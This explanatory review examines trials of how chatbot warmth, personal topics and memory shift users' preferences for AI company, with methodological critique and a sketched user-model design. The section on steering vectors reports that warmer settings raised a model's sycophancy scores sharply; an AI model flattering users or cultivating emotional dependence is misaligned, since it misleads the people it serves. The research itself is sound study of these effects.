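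| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

At the start, far fewer people wanted an AI than in the earlier studies, where 63% to 76% chose one. The alternative in those studies was a stranger, but in this one "human" could mean a friend or a therapist. This makes it harder to dismiss the increase in the personal group as a reaction to meeting an awkward stranger.

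The share of people ticking the chatbot was 11.4 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group on the first day and 24.2 points higher by the end, so the gap grew by 12.8 points. After adjusting for each person's initial answer, Shi and colleagues estimate that discussing personal topics tripled the odds of ticking the chatbot compared with discussing non-personal ones, and that open-ended conversation roughly doubled them. The comparison for ticking a human is more reliable because the starting shares were almost equal. That share fell by 8.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. The corresponding difference for open-ended conversation was not statistically significant.

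However, the starting shares for the chatbot are worrying. If the three groups were about equal in size, fair assignment would produce shares this unequal only about 4 times in 1,000. This was one of seven situations in the survey, so a large difference in one of them is less surprising than that figure suggests. But people leaving the study may also have unbalanced the groups.

Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis. The most common reasons for exclusion were missed daily tasks and missing surveys. People who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot had more reason to quit if they were in the personal group, and their departure would raise that group's starting share.

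People dropping out could also create an apparent shift. Suppose 100 people have personal conversations, after which 15 newly want the chatbot and 15 who wanted it no longer do, so the overall share wanting it is unchanged. If 10 of the disappointed people quit, the share wanting the chatbot among the remaining 90 rises by (15 − 5)/90, or 11 points. Adjusting for people's first answers would not correct this, because those 10 gave the same first answer as the people who still want the chatbot. A simple check would be to compare how many people left each topic group and what they had answered on the first day.

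### What an AI-free month would add

Fang and colleagues warn that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain changes that all participants shared. The topic comparison avoids this problem because every group went through the same month. It shows the effect of discussing personal rather than impersonal subjects with ChatGPT, but not whether four weeks of ChatGPT moved people towards AI compared with four weeks without it.

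The non-personal group's answers barely changed, which suggests that the passage of time had little effect. But four weeks of conversation about historical events could have caused a decrease that cancelled out an equal increase over time. The daily prompts may also have influenced the results, since reflecting on one's life every day might change whom a person wants to confide in, even without a chatbot. A group that wrote about the same prompts in a diary would help separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the chatbot.

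*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows how such a comparison could work. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days on an assigned task, and only one group was assigned to talk to the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers sent a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended. Shi and colleagues asked their final question on day 28, so their result doesn't show whether the preference for AI lasted once the daily conversations stopped.

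The measure also records what people said they would do, so a participant may tick "chatbot" on the last day and still call her sister when something goes wrong. The final survey came after a month of daily emails asking people to talk to ChatGPT, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue from the trial that good experiences with AI update people's beliefs about what it can offer and so redirect their later choices. They want companies to warn new users that this may happen, and regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next. But if beliefs are what changed, some of these people may have made a better-informed choice. The case for intervening would then depend on evidence that choosing AI deprives them of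 human contact they need, which the preference question doesn't measure.

The trial's other results are also a reason not to treat every move towards AI as dependence. Fang and colleagues found that the personal group ended with slightly lower emotional dependence on the chatbot than the open-ended group, even though its preference for discussing personal issues with AI had risen at least as much. But this comparison holds daily usage constant, and the open-ended group chose to talk for longer, so it no longer compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. The trial also first measured dependence after a week of use, too late to capture any change in the first few days.

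### Conversation behaviour that nobody assigned

Shi and colleagues also used a language model to measure how often 13 behaviours occurred in the conversations, seven by the user and six by the AI. Twelve of the 13 predicted the user's final answers. A user's odds of wanting a chatbot for personal issues were 1.98 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how often the AI validated their feelings, and 1.91 times as high for the same increase in how often they shared problems.

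These figures are about as large as the effects of the assigned topics, but they are weaker evidence. Personal prompts were assigned at random, but participants chose what to disclose in response, such as a painful divorce. The analysis adjusts for topic, voice or text, and each person's initial answer, but that answer only recorded whether they ticked a box. Suppose two people both left the chatbot box blank on the first day, though one nearly ticked it and the other disliked the idea. The first will probably share more problems, and a chatbot that responds to problems with sympathy will validate her more often. She is also more likely to tick the box on the last day. In the log, a preference for AI will follow validation, although in this example her initial attitude caused both.

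The causal link could also run the other way during the month. A person who is growing fonder of the chatbot may confide in it more, and it will then reply sympathetically more often as her preference grows. The same doubts apply to the trial's finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, since participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Shi and colleagues conclude from the behaviour results that emotionally engaging behaviour matters for shifting preferences. To establish that, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random and keep everything else the same.

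## Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot: dose and repetition

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. At one extreme the chatbot joked, expressed emotion, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences, and at the other it was formal and impersonal. The trials ran in Britain between April and June 2025.

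### Setting the dose

As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, written v here. Kirk and colleagues added it to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, after multiplying it by a chosen strength λ:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v.

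A positive λ makes the model seek a relationship, a negative λ makes it avoid one, and zero leaves it unchanged.

To find v, the researchers generated about 15,900 training examples, each with one relationship-seeking response and one relationship-avoiding response to the same prompt. At each training step, they chose a direction d at random, either 1 or −1, and added d × v to the activations. Let Δ be the resulting change in the logarithm of a response's probability. Training then minimised

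−log σ(dβ × [Δ(seeking response) − Δ(avoiding response)]),

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula and β is 0.1. When d is 1, the loss falls as the vector favours the seeking response. When d is −1, it falls as subtracting the vector favours the avoiding response. The same vector can therefore push the model either way.

The researchers steered the model instead of using the simpler method of prompting it to be warm or cool, because users can talk a model out of its prompt. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a less personal style, models prompted to be warm lost about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. Strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points when users asked for a change in either direction. This stability protects the random assignment. If participants could adjust their chatbot, those who liked warmth would end up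 with a warmer one whatever the researchers had assigned, which would reintroduce selection. The unsteered model was as easy to sway as the prompted ones, so the main comparison leaves it out and compares the two positive steering levels, called *warm* below, with the two negative ones, called *cool*.

The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

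### Twenty conversations or one

In the repeated-exposure trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a subject (emotional and personal matters or British policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Crossing these assignments gave 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. Every level of λ therefore had about the same mix of subjects and memory, and the researchers could use people from all the combinations to estimate the effect of each factor.

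A second trial assigned 1,506 other people to the same conditions, but they had only one session, followed by a survey about a month later.

Dropout was much lower than in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation in the repeated trial, 1,820 finished, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between arms.

### The advantage that shrank

After each conversation, participants rated their chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of cool models rose by 0.19, so about half of the change in the gap came from people who grew to like a cool model more. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.22 points on average, and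 the difference didn't change significantly over the month.

Because the researchers assigned the models at random and few people dropped out, stable user types are unlikely to explain the narrowing. Kirk and colleagues attribute it to *habituation*, in which the pleasure of an experience fades with repetition. They take the steady helpfulness ratings as evidence that people tired of the warmth but found the chatbot as useful as before.

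The helpfulness ratings count against a general change in scoring, such as everyone giving lower marks as the month went on. But the two groups rated helpfulness almost the same to begin with, so anything that pulled their ratings together would have shrunk the gap in engagingness and barely changed the gap in helpfulness.

The gap between the groups could shrink because people change what they compare their chatbot with. At first, participants can compare it only with chatbots they have used before, but after twenty sessions they may be comparing it with itself. Suppose they rate how far each conversation exceeds their expectations, and each session moves those expectations 5% closer to their assigned model. The gap then falls from 11 points to 11 × 0.95¹⁹ = 4.2, which matches the result. Yet if participants could try both models, they might still find the warm one more engaging than the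 cool one by as much as before.

### Giving everyone the same system at the end

The trial can't distinguish these explanations because participants rated only their own chatbot. Their ratings depend on both what the chatbot is like and how the month changed the participants.

Google had a similar problem with search advertisements. People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them, which its researchers call *ads blindness*. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, their clicks will differ partly because one group currently sees more ads, and partly because the groups have learned different habits. The effect of the learned habits is often much smaller. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, write that even a small seasonal change in the effect of currently seeing more ads can hide it. They found it practically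 impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model.

They changed the experiment instead by adding a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same system after the trial ends:

During the trial: difference = effect of the current system + effect of past exposure

Post-period: difference = effect of past exposure.

They also gave both groups the same system before the trial, to check that the groups started out alike.

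A post-period produces results only after the trial ends, which may take months. To follow the change as it happened, Google also drew a fresh group every day from users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. The fresh and long-term groups saw the same version, but only the long-term group was used to it. For ten changes to the ads system, the difference between the two groups grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

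These experiments followed cookies, the identifiers that websites store in a browser, so the results might reflect which cookies last longest. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely because ad quality predicted how users' behaviour changed, and they see no reason why ad quality would predict a bias in the cookies. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments at LinkedIn that also tested how people's behaviour changes under different ads.

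A post-period isolates the effect of past exposure, but it doesn't show whether tastes or beliefs changed. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Those users may simply have learned what to expect from an ad.

Kirk and colleagues describe no post-period in their trial. If they had added one, they would have learned more from two shared chatbots than from a single one. The ratings below are invented, except for the gaps of 11 points at the start and 4 at the end.

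| | Warm-model users rate a warm model | Warm-model users rate a cool model | Cool-model users rate a warm model | Cool-model users rate a cool model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 65 | Not asked | Not asked | 54 |
| After a month, if expectations moved | 62 | 51 | 69 | 58 |
| After a month, if the familiar style's appeal changed | 62 | 54 | 65 | 58 |

The trial recorded only the first and last columns of ratings, which are the same under both explanations. Having everyone rate a cool model at the end would not have distinguished the explanations, because warm-model users would have rated it lower than cool-model users under either one. Having everyone rate both models would have. If people's expectations had moved, both groups would still rate the warm model 11 points higher. If the familiar style's appeal had changed, the warm model's lead would be 8 points in one group and 7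 in the other. Asking people which of the two they would rather keep would also avoid shifting standards.

### What a first-session label teaches a reward model

Developers usually collect preference labels from brief encounters like the trial's first session. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would learn that warmth adds 11 points of engagement, although it added an average of 7.4 over the month and 4 in the last session. This error matters when warmth competes with another quality. Suppose a cooler answer is more accurate, and users value the accuracy at 6 points. The reward model would score the warm answer higher, but from about the fifteenth session users would rate the cooler one higher.

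Collecting more labels from first sessions wouldn't correct this, because a standard reward model has no input for how often the rater has encountered a style before. A developer would need labels from experienced users and a record of each user's number of previous conversations.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The evidence supports this well for ratings up to the twentieth session. After that, the forecast depends on what causes the decline. If the decline continued in a straight line, the gap would vanish at about session 32, but if expectations move by 5% each session, 2 points of it would remain.

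The cause also determines which labels a developer should trust. If warmth really loses its appeal, the later labels better reflect what regular users want. If people have only started rating what they are used to more strictly, the labels from the first session are an accurate measure of their tastes.

### How much warmth people liked

Of the five levels tested, moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the most engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship, while λ = 1 did worse. The researchers fitted curves with terms in λ, λ² and λ³, which allowed the effect of extra warmth to shrink and then reverse. They suggest that a chatbot that shows too much emotion, or claims to have lived a life, may unsettle people the way an almost human-looking robot can. Because the study tested only five levels, the effects could peak anywhere between 0 and 1.

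Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale of relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, which is below the level people liked best in the trial, so developers who followed users' ratings would have had a reason to make their models warmer. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between cool and moderately warm responses might also fail to learn that ratings fall when responses get too warm, and keep rewarding extra warmth.

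The average curve doesn't show whether moderate warmth suits most people. Suppose half of the users like λ = 0 best, half like λ = 1 best, and each person's liking falls with the square of the distance from their favourite. The average squared distance is (λ − 0.5)² + 0.25, so average liking peaks at λ = 0.5, which is nobody's favourite. If everyone's favourite were 0.5, the curve would have the same shape but be higher. Each participant tried only one level, so the trial can't distinguish these two populations without further assumptions. Letting each person try several levels would make it possible to tell them apart.

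### Wanting AI company afterwards

Participants in the repeated trial said at the start and the end how likely they were to seek out AI assistants in general for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. After adjusting for their first answers, those with warm models ended 5.83 points higher on the 100-point scale than those with cool ones (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46). Those assigned emotional subjects ended 7.37 points higher than those assigned politics, but the chatbot also had instructions to argue for one side in the political conversations.

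A shared question like this is closer to a post-period measurement than participants' ratings of their own chatbots are. But people may still have pictured the assistant they had just used for a month. A participant with a cool model might expect little comfort from "AI assistants" because hers had offered little. The 5.83-point difference is between two groups of chatbot users, so it doesn't show how much warm models raised interest and how much cool ones lowered it.

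Beliefs changed too. By the end, people with warm models rated AI 11.0 points higher than the others did for *seeming* conscious and 4.9 points higher for *being* conscious. If chatbots appeal as companions partly because people believe they have feelings, some of the new interest in AI company would come from a change in belief.

In the single-session trial, warmth had no significant effect on the same question a month later (the estimate was 0.63 points). Repetition may explain the difference between the two trials, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. People who volunteer to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from those who volunteer for one session.

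This problem is most serious when comparing the two samples' overall answers. At the end, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to their chatbot before the researchers shut it down. In the repeated trial 43.9% did so, compared with 28.0% in the single-session trial. Attachment may have grown over the month, or the people who signed up for a month may have been more inclined to say goodbye from the start. Comparing 5.83 with 0.63 is safer because the researchers randomly assigned the models within each trial. That comparison assumes that the two samples would have responded to warmth in the same way, but not that they were equally interested in AI.

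The trials also surveyed people at different times, the repeated trial on the day of the last conversation and the single-session trial weeks afterward. One conversation might have raised interest by 5 points for an afternoon, and the effect of twenty might also fade within a month. Researchers could randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, then survey both groups on the last day and again a month later.

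### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together but can diverge, as they do in some addictions. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by *separation distress*, which is how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

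Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with warm models than with cool ones. Across all groups it rose by 1.92 points per week, and faster with warmer models. But people's sense of being understood by their chatbot fell by 1.70 points per week. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that wanting can persist or grow while liking fades.

However, distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On the first three Fridays, the conversations were due to resume after the weekend. Someone whose attachment never changed could still feel sadder on the fourth Friday, and the difference might well be larger for people who enjoyed their chatbot more. Telling half of the participants that they could keep the chatbot for another month would help separate growing attachment from sadness about losing it.

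The researchers also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, then sorted participants into four profiles by the direction of the two trends.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rises | Rises | 44.8% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falls | Falls | 19.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | Rises | Falls | 12.7% |
| Decoupled dependency | Falls | Rises | 23.4% |

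To compare how common the dependency profile was in different arms, they calculated the *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine of how many people must be exposed for one more to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the others).

The number was 20 for warm models compared with cool ones, so the dependency profile was 5 percentage points more common with warm models. The reported odds ratio of 1.32 implies shares of roughly 26% and 21%. The number was 28 for emotional subjects compared with political ones, and 12 for a warm model and emotional subjects together compared with a cool model and politics. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase. The result for emotional subjects (p = 0.037) would probably not have been significant by the usual two-sided test.

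"Harm" here means belonging to the profile. Warm models had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health over the month.

### Is the profile a trait or a result?

If the fourth profile were entirely a stable type, random assignment would have made it about equally common among people with warm and cool models. It wasn't, so for at least some people the profile depended on which chatbot they got. A company that stored "prone to dependency" in its user model for anyone whose record fits the profile would be treating as stable something the chatbot may have caused.

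The number needed to harm reflects only the net difference, so it doesn't show how many people developed the profile because of a warm model. If warm models caused the profile in 5 people in 100 and prevented it in none, the number would be 20. It would also be 20 if they caused it in 15 people and prevented it in 10 who would have developed it with a cool model.

The roughly 21% of the cool group with the profile also may not have been prone to dependency from the start. People fit the profile if their liking drifts down slightly while their wanting drifts up slightly, and small trends can arise by chance. According to the table's row totals, wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two were independent, both would happen in 0.682 × 0.425 = 29% of people. The actual share was only 23.4%, because liking and wanting tended to move together.

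The last week also affects the classification. Someone whose weekly distress scores were 40, 40, 40 and 50 has an upward trend of 3 points per week, even though nothing changed until the trial was about to end. Average liking fell with warm models and rose with cool ones, so more warm-model users would have a downward trend in liking and fit the dependency profile, even if warmth had no effect on wanting. If the fall in liking reflects higher expectations, part of the extra "dependency" also reflects those expectations.

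Lasting differences between people mattered for other outcomes. After allowing for the assigned conditions, heavy AI users ended the trial 19.9 points more interested in AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. People who had said beforehand that they liked the idea of sociable AI also scored higher than sceptics, often by more than 15 points. These gaps exceed the 5.83-point effect of warmth, much as first choices outweighed the assigned partner in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. However, earlier AI use may have created some of that enthusiasm. The researchers also tested whether such characteristics made people more sensitive to warm, emotional conversations, but none of the 104 tests was significant after correcting for multiple testing.

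Researchers could test whether the dependency profile is a trait by giving the same people a second month with a chatbot whose warmth is randomly assigned. If the profile is a trait, the same people would tend to show it again whichever chatbot they got, but if the chatbot produced it, it would change with the chatbot's warmth.

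## Five days of personalised advice: what a user model learns and what exposure changes

A company can build a user model from what a person says about herself before first using a chatbot, or from what she says while using it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a trial at Google DeepMind. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships.

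### A profile from before and a memory from during

All participants first completed a survey, which typically took 26 minutes, about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three arms. In the survey arm, a language model turned the person's answers into a short profile, and the chatbot received the same profile every day. In the memory arm, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated each night. In the control arm, the chatbot had no personal information and started afresh every day.

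People answered the survey before the first of the five conversations, so the survey profile can't contain anything the conversations produced, but the memory can. The second day's topic, for example, was how people like to give and receive affection. If the chatbot suggests to a woman that she values practical favours more than compliments, and she agrees, the memory may list this as a fact about her, and the next day's advice will build on it.

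A memory also depends on what people talked about. On the third day, the researchers asked participants to discuss their boundaries and suggested choosing a relationship that drained them. Many memories from then on will therefore have included a draining relationship, whether or not it was much on the person's mind.

The instructions for writing the memory avoided a common mistake by specifying concrete evidence, such as a person's fond childhood memories of eating fondue, rather than the conclusion that she likes fondue. But they didn't cover the date of each fact or whether the person or the chatbot had raised it first, and each new summary incorporated the previous one.

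### What changed without any personalisation

Participants answered the same questions after every conversation. The table shows how much the answers changed per session in the control arm, and how much more or less they changed in the other two arms.

| Measure | Control: change per session | Effect size (d) | Memory: difference from control | Survey: difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
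| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation felt | +0.11 | 0.12 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Personal disclosures, counted by a language model | +0.16 | 0.13 | +0.10 | Not reported |
| Willingness to act on the advice | +0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Only the differences from control for disclosures (0.10) and advice (0.05) were statistically significant. The effect sizes divide each change by the variation that remains after accounting for each person's usual level. That variation is smaller than the variation between people, so these effect sizes look larger than those calculated in the standard way.

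Closeness rose by 0.18 points per session with the memory chatbot, or 0.72 points from the first day to the fifth. It rose by 0.60 points in the control arm, where the chatbot remembered nothing, and the 0.12-point difference could easily be chance. A study of the memory chatbot alone would have been misleading, because researchers might well have concluded from it that people grow closer to a chatbot that remembers them.

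Without a control arm, the study would have suggested that memory made participants more accepting of people seeking emotional support from AI, when if anything it limited the increase. Acceptance rose by 0.45 points on average over the five days, but the memory arm ended 0.18 points below the control arm. If the arms were equal in size and started out alike, acceptance rose by about 0.36 points in the memory arm and 0.54 in the control arm.

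Participants noticed the personalisation, rating the memory chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control chatbot and the survey chatbot 0.94 points more. Yet average closeness was almost the same in all three arms, at 4.16 for control, 4.18 for memory and 4.22 for survey. In the four-week trial of warm and cool models, memory also had no detectable effect on how appealing people found the chatbot.

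### What "exposure" could mean

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes. But participants in every arm talked to an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of anything else the arms had in common.

The topic also changed from day to day. The first was what people value in a healthy relationship, the fourth was a time when someone had hurt them, and the fifth was a difficult conversation they needed to have. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the topics. People will probably disclose more about an old hurt than about their ideals, even to a chatbot they have never used before. They may also find advice more useful when they have a real conversation to plan. Randomising the order for each person would have separated the effect of the topic from the effect of the day.

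Participants also spent the five days thinking about their relationships and answering questions about AI. Like the 28-day ChatGPT trial, this one had no diary group, so its results can't separate the effects of these activities from those of the AI. Even if the AI caused the changes, some may be belief updates rather than preference changes, since ratings of the chatbot's competence also rose, by 0.14 points per session.

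Attrition matters less here than in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout didn't differ significantly between arms (p = 0.22). The analysis covers the same 992 people on every day, so the averages can't have risen just because dissatisfied users left. Those who left might have lowered the averages if they had stayed, but their closeness ratings would have had to fall by about 5.5 points each on a 1-to-7 scale to cancel the rise.

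The smaller differences between arms are less certain. About a tenth of participants left, so even with similar dropout rates across arms, a gap of 0.2 points could appear if the people who left one arm would have scored 2 points lower than those who left another.

### Advice from the chatbot and from people

After the first conversation, people in both personalised arms were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. The gap was 0.34 points on a 7-point scale in the memory arm (d = −0.35) and 0.39 points in the survey arm (d = −0.41).

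The memory chatbot had no information about users on the first day, so memory can't have caused its gap that day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the instructions might have caused it. Both personalised chatbots were told to give very few generic replies and to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, while the control chatbot was given neither instruction. Elsewhere, the researchers suggest that people disliked a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon. That could be true of the survey arm, but it doesn't explain the memory chatbot's first-day gap well, since that chatbot didn't yet know anything about them.

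The first day is therefore a baseline for the memory arm, with the same instructions but no memory. If memory changed how people took advice, the gap should have widened or narrowed from the second day on. It narrowed by only 0.02 points per session, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the survey arm, the gap roughly halved over the five days, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046, not corrected for the number of outcomes tested).

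The trial also included a more direct test of whether people rely on a chatbot too much. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither kind of personalisation led people to copy more of the impossible ones.

Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an AI chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for personal advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory arms but not in the survey arm. The change in comfort with experts, relative to the chatbot, was 0.30 points higher in the survey arm than in the control arm (d = 0.29). The same difference for friends was 0.25 points and was not statistically significant.

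The evidence for the fall itself is harder to interpret. After adjusting for first answers, participants in the control arm ended 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend than asking the chatbot. This could mean that they had become less comfortable asking friends, or more comfortable asking the chatbot. The wording also changed, because the first question referred to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini and the last to the chatbot the person had just used for five days. People may feel more comfortable with a particular chatbot they know than with chatbots in general, without having changed their minds about either chatbots or friends.

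The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a friend. But people felt just as close to it as to the other two chatbots, which counts against that explanation.

### Labelling a preference as stable

Outside a trial, a company usually has one record per user and no control arm, but it may still want its user model to distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones. *EpiPersona* (2026) includes a prompt for doing this with a language model, using a single comparison. The model is given a conversation, the reply the user chose and the one she rejected, and has to name the stable preference behind the choice. The prompt defines a stable preference as one that carries over to other conversations and is unlikely to change with the situation.

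One choice can't show either of those things, so the language model has to rely on general knowledge about which preferences tend to last. This may work for someone who asks for vegetarian recipes, but a user who picks the gentler of two replies may just have had a bad day. The prompt lets the model return nothing, which will often be the right answer.

Studies of personality suggest how unreliable a single observation can be. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) estimates that only about 27% of the variation in how people express psychological traits comes from lasting differences between them. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), the data came from Reddit, and the remaining variation includes measurement noise as well as real changes from one situation to another. With a share of 27%, two observations of the same person would have a correlation of 0.27. Two averages of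 ten independent observations each would have a correlation of

(10 × 0.27) / (1 + 9 × 0.27) = 0.79.

Preferences between chatbot replies may be more or less stable than these traits. Either way, a user model needs observations from many different situations to identify lasting preferences.

### Labels that come before the dialogue

Researchers can avoid having to infer a preference by choosing it first and then generating a conversation to match. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) does this for 360 simulated users. Its software gives each user a set of preferences, changes some of them after life events, and has language models write six months of conversations with an assistant. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at that point. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct frameworks.

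They used simulated users because a real conversation can fit several histories of what the user wanted, while with simulated users the right answer is known. Each test question offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of them usually suits the old preference. The researchers tested 25 language models. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Both differences are small, and the models also did badly on preferences that had never changed.

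A further test is more useful for designing a user model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 questions with only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. When the system instead wrote notes on the conversations and answered from those, the original scores fell to 21.5% and 42%, even though it was instructed to record changed preferences.

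The researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to find out how often life events should change the simulated users' preferences. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Of the 470 events analysed, 17.5% met this criterion.

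Noise alone could produce that figure. If each of the six ratings had a 13% chance of moving 3 points by chance, independently of the others, 17.8% of events would count as changing preferences even if none had any effect. The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, but that average includes only changes of at least 3 points. The dataset also records planned events that people cancelled or postponed. If ratings moved as often after those, the events would probably not be the cause.

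### Can written labels stand in for real people?

Li and colleagues checked their labels by showing annotators a user's old preference and her account of the life event. Most annotators picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. This shows that people expect the same changes the software simulated, but not that the events would really cause them. In one simulated history, a restaurant owner's community helps her rebuild after a fire, and she then wants a joyful tone instead of a serene one, though another owner might want the opposite.

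The simulation also leaves out the assistant's effect on a user's preferences. Only life events change them, even over six months of conversation. A user model trained on these histories would learn to attribute every change to the user's life outside the chat. It might pass the benchmark and still be wrong about someone whose taste for warm replies came from the assistant.

*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) had human workers write dialogues over several sessions. After each session, the researchers extracted the preferences it mentioned and confirmed them with the worker who had written it. This catches misreadings, but the design assumed that each worker's preferences on a topic stayed the same throughout, so it can't validate a method for detecting change. Written labels can show that a system misses a change it should have detected, but testing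 whether it can identify the cause of a real change requires researchers to vary people's experience at random.

### An illustrative user model

A company could build some of that variation into the user model. The design below is an untested illustration. It keeps the profile from before the first conversation separate from later data, dates each entry, and records what the assistant had been doing at the time.

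| Date | Evidence | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Chose the warmer reply in 3 of 10 pairs | She had not used the assistant yet |
| 20 April | Thanked the assistant for a sympathetic reply | Three weeks of warm replies, which the assistant started after she mentioned a bad day |
| 2 May | Asked for shorter answers because of a new job | She raised it herself |
| 1 June | Chose the warmer reply in 6 of 10 similar pairs | Two weeks of warm replies, assigned by chance |

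A running summary would probably reduce this to "likes warm, short answers". The separate entries show that the evidence for short answers came from her, but the evidence for warmth came after the assistant had become warm.

The last entry is a retest. Every month for a year, the system uses either a warm or a plain style for two weeks, then gives her ten new pairs of replies that differ in warmth about as much as the original pairs. It uses each style six times, in random order.

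| Result of the retests | What the user model could record |
|---|---|
| Same as the first profile after both styles | Stable so far |
| Changed by the same amount after both styles | Changed, but not because of the most recent style |
| Warmer after warm weeks, plainer after plain weeks | Depends on what she has just been using |
| Varies widely after either style | Too noisy to say |

Suppose she chooses the warmer reply 60% of the time after weeks of warm replies and 45% of the time after weeks of plain ones. With 60 choices after each style, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a year of retests wouldn't show whether her preference depends on the style. Across 200 such users, the margin for the average gap would be about 2 points, even if the effect varied by about 10 points from user to user. The company could learn its style's average effect on users, but little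 about the effect on any one of them.

The first profile deserves the most effort because the company can't repeat it later. If a user picks the warmer reply in 3 of 10 pairs, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, and using 40 pairs would halve it.

The retests would also miss long-lasting effects. If warm replies affect her answers for months, they will still do so after the plain weeks, and the gap will shrink. A permanent effect would look like the change in the second row of the table, which is unrelated to the recent style. To detect it, the company would have to assign some users the plain style for the whole year and compare them with users who had the warm one.

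The company could also ask her whether her preferences have changed, since one explicit sentence helped the language models in *HorizonBench* so much. The question shouldn't reveal the system's guess, because Wu's experiment on choice blindness suggests that she might simply agree with it. Users would have to consent to the random changes of style, and the company should limit these to conversations where the wrong tone does no harm, so that a person in distress doesn't get a plain reply by chance.
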